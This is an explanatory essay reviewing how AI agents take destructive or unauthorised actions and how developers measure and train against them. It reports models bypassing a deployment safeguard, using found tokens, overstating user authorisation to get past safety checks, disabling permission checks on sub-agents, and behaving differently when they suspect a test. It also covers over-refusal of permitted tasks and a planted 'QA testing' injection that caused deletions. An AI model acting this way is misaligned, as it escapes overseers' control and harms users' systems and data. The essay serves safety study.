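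OpenAI trained Astra for these situations by having it work through many examples of how the principles in its *Model Spec* apply in practice, including examples of common sense in tasks that use tools. It also penalised unauthorized actions when they came up in other training tasks. OpenAI describes this training only in general terms and doesn't say how many examples it used or how large the penalties were.

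### Severe misbehaviour in simulated use

The workplace tests consist of traps, so their results don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work. To estimate that, OpenAI takes conversations from past internal coding tasks, keeps everything up to the last step, and has the new model continue from there. Another model simulates the results of tool calls. A monitor grades the new ending on OpenAI's severity scale, where deleting cloud data without asking is level 3.

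In the GPT-5.5 card, 0.01% of endings were at level 3, the same as for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, with an increase of similar size when OpenAI's own staff used the model. OpenAI suspects Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause. To evaluate Astra, OpenAI ran it and Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's endings (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at level 3 or above.

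Those figures don't show that Sol is 13 times worse than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI changed the severity levels between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards. By the time of the Astra card, it had expanded the categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. Sol and Astra can be compared because OpenAI used the same tasks and monitor for both.

Some of the drop in flags could come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. The monitor judges a model largely by its chain of thought, the working text it writes before it acts, and in other tests OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. This problem matters less for deletions, since OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious from the actions alone.

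However, Sol's reasoning may be part of why it looked worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behaviour easier to detect.

OpenAI describes four of Astra's level 3 cases, none of which is a deletion. In one, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed only the main branch to go into production, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried again. The user had clearly asked for the deployment but hadn't said Astra could change the safeguard. In another, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

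Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became less common. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so such searches can lead to destructive actions.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two new tests of destructive behaviour. Anthropic built them because early versions of the model had sometimes taken reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal.

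In the first, Claude is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, and it is short of time and can't consult a person. Anthropic counts it as a failure if the model takes a destructive action or is ineffective, which means refusing before it has found a real obstacle or giving up without looking for a safe alternative. To pass, it has to research the problem and then act prudently.

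Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, a significant improvement on every earlier Claude model. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.44, because Anthropic requires only a reasonable effort, while OpenAI also requires a correct result.

In Anthropic's test, a model simulates the tools, so nothing real is at risk, but some errors that happen with real tools are unlikely to occur. For example, a simulated shell probably wouldn't reproduce the quotation-mark error in Cursor that wiped a C: drive, unless someone had thought to include it.

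For the second test, Anthropic searched its staff's Claude Code records for cases in which Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted files, forced Git operations or killed running jobs without explicit permission. It cut each record off just before the destructive action, had both models write the next step, and used another model to judge the result.

Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on original records from either model, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the records. Records of a model's mistakes contain situations that model handles badly, so each set is probably harder for the model that produced it. Using both sets let Anthropic be fairly confident about which model was more careful, but not about how large the difference was.

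Both models repeated a destructive action less than half the time, which Anthropic takes as a sign that such behaviour is abnormal for them. The test can't show how rare the behaviour is in ordinary use, because it used only records chosen for containing a mistake.

Anthropic also checked whether Claude told the user what it had done, scoring each conversation in a separate simulated set for reckless tool use and for deception. In these conversations, the final version of Mythos Preview never took a seriously destructive action without fully disclosing it. An honest report can limit the damage, whereas in the Replit case the agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore his data.

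Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals suggests that it represents these actions as transgressions while taking them. If so, training models to recognise dangerous actions better won't be enough, because in these cases the model already detects that something is wrong and acts anyway. But a model could represent an action as breaking a rule without having worked out what the user would lose.

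Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers behaviour related to destructive actions in a broad automated audit, in which another model creates situations and grades Claude's responses. It has no separate section on destructive actions. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier released models to ignore explicit constraints. However, it was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass required human approval, and it more readily accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. An agent with that second weakness might drop `customers_old` because a note in a shared file says that the owner has agreed.

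In monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model tried to get around a safety check by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

The card also reports that some practice environments for operating a computer had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login details, and the model then did similar things in environments it hadn't trained on. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training. A reward for finishing a task can teach a model to get past a barrier its designers meant it to respect, even when other training teaches caution.

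Anthropic says it trains Claude to follow the values in *Claude's Constitution*, but the cards describe no equivalent of OpenAI's simulated user. Outsiders therefore can't tell which part of the training made Mythos Preview less destructive.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model could suspect a test without writing about it, and this check would miss those cases.

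Anthropic examines its models' internal workings for signs that they suspect a test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of its latest model, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's investigators found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a decision in 43% of audit conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the suspicion made the model safer, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is unclear how much of a good audit score would carry over to real work.

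Outside testers provide some check on the developers' own results. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the attacks on real systems during its security exercises and a later case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. It also says that its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and found frequent signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way.

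## How well does the learned judgment hold for new tools and situations?

A model that does well on its developer's tests will still encounter tools, companies and sequences of events that its training didn't include. Its general knowledge should help, because its pretraining text covers far more software than anybody could simulate. But a model can recognize that an action is dangerous and still take it in the middle of a task.

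### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this gap with ToolEmu's simulated tasks. They collected 934 recorded runs, and a model judged 524 of them to contain a risky action. After removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand, they kept 328 runs and turned each into three tests:

- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description, such as a user whose disk is nearly full and an agent that deletes files without checking whether they matter. It passes if it answers that the action is risky.
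- **Identification.** The model reads the record of the run itself, with its tool calls and results, and passes if it answers that the run is risky.
- **Execution.** The model takes over the run before the risky action and continues it. A grading model scores its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 is a pass.

The table shows pass rates for six of the nine models. For the last two columns, Tang and colleagues repeated the execution test with safety instructions in the prompt, and then with a verifier. The verifier is a second copy of the same model that uses a summary of the situation in general terms to criticise each proposed action before it runs.

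| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
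| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The knowledge scores are less impressive than they look because every test case is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The execution scores exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary use because Tang and colleagues selected runs in which an agent had already gone wrong.

The verifier's effect is harder to explain away. Averaged over the eight models tested this way, the execution pass rate rose from 14% to 45% with safety instructions and to 69% with the verifier. The verifier has no information that the agent lacks, so the agents must have had much of the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. The summary seems to matter too. In one case, a verifier without it flagged the date range of some financial data, while a verifier with it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without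 the user's consent.

All nine models date from 2023 to early 2025. The more capable ones were no better at acting safely on the risks they could identify, but later models have improved. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, ran newer models on ToolEmu with two graders. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, the average safety score rose from 1.54 to 2.62 out of 3 with one grader and from 1.17 to 2.28 with the other, and helpfulness rose slightly. GPT-5.2, however, scored a little lower than GPT-5 on safety with both graders.

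The gap hasn't closed either. In their test of how agents respond to risk, Shang and colleagues also wrote paired versions of a scenario that differ in whether the agent can do what the user asked without causing harm. For example, a smart-home agent asked to switch off whatever isn't needed can leave the refrigerator running. If asked to switch off everything, it can't comply without causing harm, so it should object or suggest something else.

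| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 5.4% to 7.4% | 26.8% to 40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0% to 21.5% | 57.9% to 82.6% |

Models that recognised the risk in their reasoning generally acted more safely, but some recognised it and went ahead anyway. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) classifies this as a separate type of failure, which also covers agents that warn the user only after producing something unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in their message while making the forbidden tool call, so a user who read only the message would think the model had not acted.

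### Judging by appearances

An agent may also get the right answer for the wrong reason, by reacting to alarming words. *AgentBoundary* separates how risky a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. A language model starts from a harmful task and writes three related ones that use the same tools and similar steps. A family of four tasks about deletion might look like this:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
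|---|---|---|
| Looks risky | Wipe every account in a disposable copy made for a recovery drill | Wipe every account in another company's live system |
| Looks routine | Tidy up inactive accounts in the user's own test data | Tidy up inactive accounts that belong to a team that hasn't agreed |

An agent that reacts to the wording will refuse the drill and tidy up the other team's accounts. The benchmark has 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks, and a language model simulates the tools. People checked a larger pool of 2,787 families, and 98.0% of their judgments confirmed the contrast between the risky-looking permitted task and the routine-looking forbidden one.

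The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and software. This table shows some of the results for the two kinds of task with misleading appearances.

| Model | Completed permitted tasks that look risky | Acted safely on forbidden tasks that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
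| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The best models were almost never fooled by a harmless appearance, so they weren't relying on alarming words to find danger. But they held back on most of the permitted work that looked dangerous. Comparing the two Qwen models suggests that the cause was caution rather than inability, because the "uncensored" version completed 90.2% of the same tasks, though it also did far more harm. Some of the caution may be reasonable, since an agent that stops to ask for permission hasn't completed the task, and a user might want to be asked before a mass deletion.

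The software around the model also affected how often it completed permitted tasks that looked risky. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of them in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which instructs the agent to keep using its tools until the task is done. Its safety on the forbidden tasks barely changed.

The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite an agent's reasoning before each action, without changing the agent. Over ten combinations, completion of permitted tasks that look risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks that look routine rose by 5.4. With GPT-5.5, completion doubled to 57.8% and safety on the forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%, though overall safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. An untrained model in the same role raised completion to 46.7% but cut safety on the forbidden tasks to 87.6%. Training therefore taught the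 small model something about which actions to allow, as well as making the agent more willing to act.

The small model didn't train on the test families, but the researchers built its training families on the same principle as the test families, so the gains may be smaller on a company's own tools. About half of the benchmark's families concern cybercrime, and the benchmark varies permission rather than reversibility, so an agent could do well on it without ever checking for a backup.

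### When earlier steps make an action unsafe

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final action the same and changes the steps before it. In one case, an agent fills in a review form for a marketing partner and submits it. This is fine if the form contains only totals for a group of customers, but it discloses personal data if earlier steps added customers' identities and purchase histories. In another case, an agent publishes a product update that needed approval, and only the earlier steps show whether anyone had approved it.

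The main set has 100 risky workflows, each paired with a harmless one that ends in the same action. Cong and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to judge the final action under two conditions. With only the action and the company's policy, it caught 9% of the violations. When it also had the earlier steps and records such as approvals, and had to work out the current state first, it caught 96% and allowed 94% of the harmless workflows. Four other models caught 7% to 13% in the first condition and 88% to 97% in the second.

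The low figure is partly due to the design, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote the cases to make the final action look innocent. The high figure is more informative. Even a small model from 2024 could judge these cases when the researchers gave it the facts, though it didn't have to find them itself.

Access to the earlier steps alone wasn't enough. A set of rules that used the whole history without working out the state left 92% of the state-dependent violations in place. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to write checking code from safety requirements, left 39%.

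Cong and colleagues also examined four weeks of records from an online retailer's marketing agent. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of workflows ended in a visible violation, but 61% had unresolved risk by the benchmark's measure. In a typical case, the agent was about to send an outside marketing platform a campaign draft that contained internal pricing. The same kind of language-model auditor produced these figures, so they may reflect its mistakes, though it agreed well with human labels on the benchmark (a kappa of 0.88).

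### Why safe behaviour may transfer badly

Some safety training carries over to new tools. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) used one kind of tool to train a defence against harmful requests split over several messages. On eight other kinds of tool, attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time. But malicious requests are a different problem from an agent's honest mistakes about the state of its environment.

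*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that safe behaviour should transfer less well than the ability to do the task, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. Deleting an old customer table takes almost the same command as deleting an old invoice table, but the safe way to delete each one depends on its backups and on who still reads it.

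They prove a version of this for a simple kind of system from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. The system's state is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and it changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ are fixed. Another matrix, $Q$, defines the task by setting the penalty for each departure from the target, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the penalty for acting.

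For each task, the agent chooses its action by multiplying the state by a matrix $K$. If the agent ignores safety, its best choice is $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, which minimizes the average cost under random disturbances. A safe agent uses $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, which does best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. A teacher shows the agent the right matrix for some tasks, and the agent must work out the rest.

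How hard this is depends on how sharply $K$ changes as the task changes. The Lipschitz constant, written Lip, is the largest change in $K$ per unit of change in $Q$. If it is 2, a task that differs by 0.1 needs a matrix that differs by at most 0.2, so a nearby training task is a good guide. If it is 200, the difference could be as large as 20. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\ \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

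In this formula, $\|A\|$ measures how much of the state carries over to the next step, $\|B\|$ measures how strongly actions affect the system, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ is larger when actions are penalized less. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the extreme values of $A$, $B$ and $R$ coincide.

If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\|A\|)$. When $\|A\|$ is 0.05, the fraction is about 3.3, so the safe rule changes at least 3.3 times as sharply as the unsafe one. When $\|A\|$ is 0.2, the fraction is about 0.83, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe rule is harder to learn. In simulations, the safe rule changed more sharply even in such cases.

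The proof needs three assumptions. The system has to settle quickly on its own, which in this example means that $\|A\|$ is below about 0.26. The matrices have to be symmetric and commute with each other, so that the problem splits into separate problems with one number each. A third, mild condition rules out certain zero values. Slutzky and colleagues also rely on other research for the link between a high Lipschitz constant and poor generalisation.

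The idea was also tested on less tidy systems. In each, a model learned to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The error is the distance between the model's output and the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
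| Simulated quadcopter | Prepares for wind | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-records test is the closest to a language-model agent at work. A version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters learned from GPT-5.2 to do tasks such as creating an account for a named person. The safe teacher also told the user before saving personal information and warned about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the model's error was about 53% higher when it learned from the safe teacher.

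That error measures how far the model departs from the teacher, not how much harm it does, so a model that warned the user more often than the teacher did would also score worse. The model is tiny by current standards, and it learned only by imitation, whereas developers of leading models also use reinforcement learning. The theory covers preparing for disturbances but not avoiding forbidden actions, which is closer to the problem of an agent that must not delete the only copy of something.

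Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for a representation of tasks that makes the relation between task and safe behaviour simpler. For deletions, one candidate is to describe every target by the same few facts, such as whether a tested copy exists and who can restore it. Customer tables and invoice tables then look much more alike, and training on paired states pushes a model toward using such facts.

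### Whether later training erases it

Developers usually continue training a model to be useful after teaching it to be careful, and earlier research on chat models found that this could reduce their safety. Plaut tested whether the same happens to agents, using four small open-weight models and half of ToolEmu's 144 tasks for training. All four models were careless at first, so he used a form of preference training that favoured safe runs, then trained them again to favour helpful ones.

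To measure what survived, he compared safety scores after three kinds of training:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}.$$

If a model scored 1.40 after helpfulness training alone, 2.40 after safety training alone and 2.24 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, its persistence would be 0.84. This was also the average across the four models, whose individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. Models trained in the reverse order, first for helpfulness and then for safety, kept on average only 4% to 11% of their gain in helpfulness.

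In one of Plaut's examples, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't say how much. Before the safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing medication order. After training, it asked the user for the dose.

Asking the user is safe, but a better agent would often use its tools to settle the question and then act. ToolEmu's graders typically gave runs like this top marks for both safety and helpfulness, and Plaut's training data included some of them. Yet none of his trained models learned to score highly on both, even when he rewarded both at once. Across all his set-ups, models that gained in safety lost in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$). The behavior that carried over to new tools may therefore be mainly a tendency to stop and ask, which a model can keep without learning to judge state.

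This result is compatible with Slutzky and colleagues' findings because the studies measured different things. Plaut measured whether caution persists after more training, while Slutzky and colleagues measured whether careful behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks than careless behaviour. Plaut scored his models on tasks they hadn't trained on, so some caution carried over, but those tasks came from the same benchmark. He also can't rule out that the caution persisted because the helpfulness training was weak.

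### Can training install this judgment at all?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that it can't, and that developers should enforce the safety of actions outside the model. Their argument starts from a contrast with chatbots. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from the text. An action is harmful because of its relation to something else, namely the authority that the user granted. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is what the user granted, the agent shows restraint only if

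$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A.$$

The command `delete_user(7731)` looks the same whether or not the user authorised it, and whether it came from the user or from a planted instruction. Li and Zhao argue that this information is missing from what the model reads. If so, training can only teach the model to react to surface features that happen to correlate with danger.

They support this with three studies from their own research group. In one, models trained to resist planted instructions learned to react to particular words. A single word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on harmless tasks fell by up to 40% when the topic was unfamiliar.

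In another study, models with this kind of training failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They were also more vulnerable to some attacks. When an attacker planted a request to demonstrate account deletion "as part of QA testing", the original model refused, while the trained one deleted the account in 78% of such attacks.

The last study tested leading models with no such defence. The agent used only the authority it needed from start to finish in fewer than 15% of requests. Li and Zhao attribute this to tool design. A narrow tool often requires the agent to name a folder or an account, while a broad one requires little or nothing, so the broad one is easier to call.

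Their remedy is a separate program between the agent and its tools that records what the user has granted. It compares each proposed action with that record, then allows the action, narrows it or passes it to a person. Because the comparison is mechanical, it can't pick up misleading cues. They make two falsifiable claims: that safety training can leave a model less safe than no training, and that no training on inputs and outputs can make a model act safely when the input lacks the relevant facts.

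However, an agent can often look up the missing facts. It can list the tables in a snapshot or find out who owns an account, and the agent loop adds the answer to the text it reads next. In tests by Cong and colleagues, the same small model caught 9% of violations without those facts and 96% with them. Li and Zhao's second claim is right where no check could reveal the answer, as in the result that Zhao and colleagues proved, and the agent then has to ask the user.

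This reply works better for reversibility than for permission. The agent can check a storage system for a backup, but the only evidence that the owner agreed is often a sentence in a file, which an attacker could have written. A record of permissions that nobody can change by writing to the agent is safer than the agent's reading of such a file. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 too readily accepted claims of authorisation supports Li and Zhao on this point.

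There is also evidence against the view that training teaches only surface cues. Training has lowered measured errors in released models, including in OpenAI's tests without a written confirmation policy, and the small trained model in *AgentBoundary* improved on both completion and safety on average. These results don't refute the claim that safety training can backfire, since one clear case is enough to establish that. Li and Zhao's first two studies don't show that training on state must fail, because they concern defences against planted instructions, not agents trained to check for backups.

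The remaining reply is that outside rules need judgment too. If the record allows the agent to delete old customer tables in the test system, someone or something still has to decide which tables are old and whether this is the test system. If the record names `customers_old` exactly, the program will let the agent drop it whether or not a copy exists, because the user granted that authority. Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks first among their open problems. They also list how often such a program would wrongly block actions, which POLAR's fixed entries for shop returns did.

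Outside checks that use a language model do judge the situation, but they also have weaknesses. In *AgentBoundary*, GuardAgent raised GPT-5.5's safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine from 99.5% to 99.9%, but cut its completion of permitted tasks that looked risky from 28.7% to 18.2%. Tang and colleagues' verifier, a copy of the agent's own model, did better. It sits outside the agent, as Li and Zhao recommend, but its judgment comes from training, which they say can't supply that judgment.

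Such a check can be quick and cheap. The auditor that Cong and colleagues ran on the marketing agent took a median of 0.43 seconds per action and cost about $0.0028. At that rate, checking every call in a 200-call session would add about a minute and a half and 56 cents. A company could avoid most of that by checking only the actions with effects outside the conversation.
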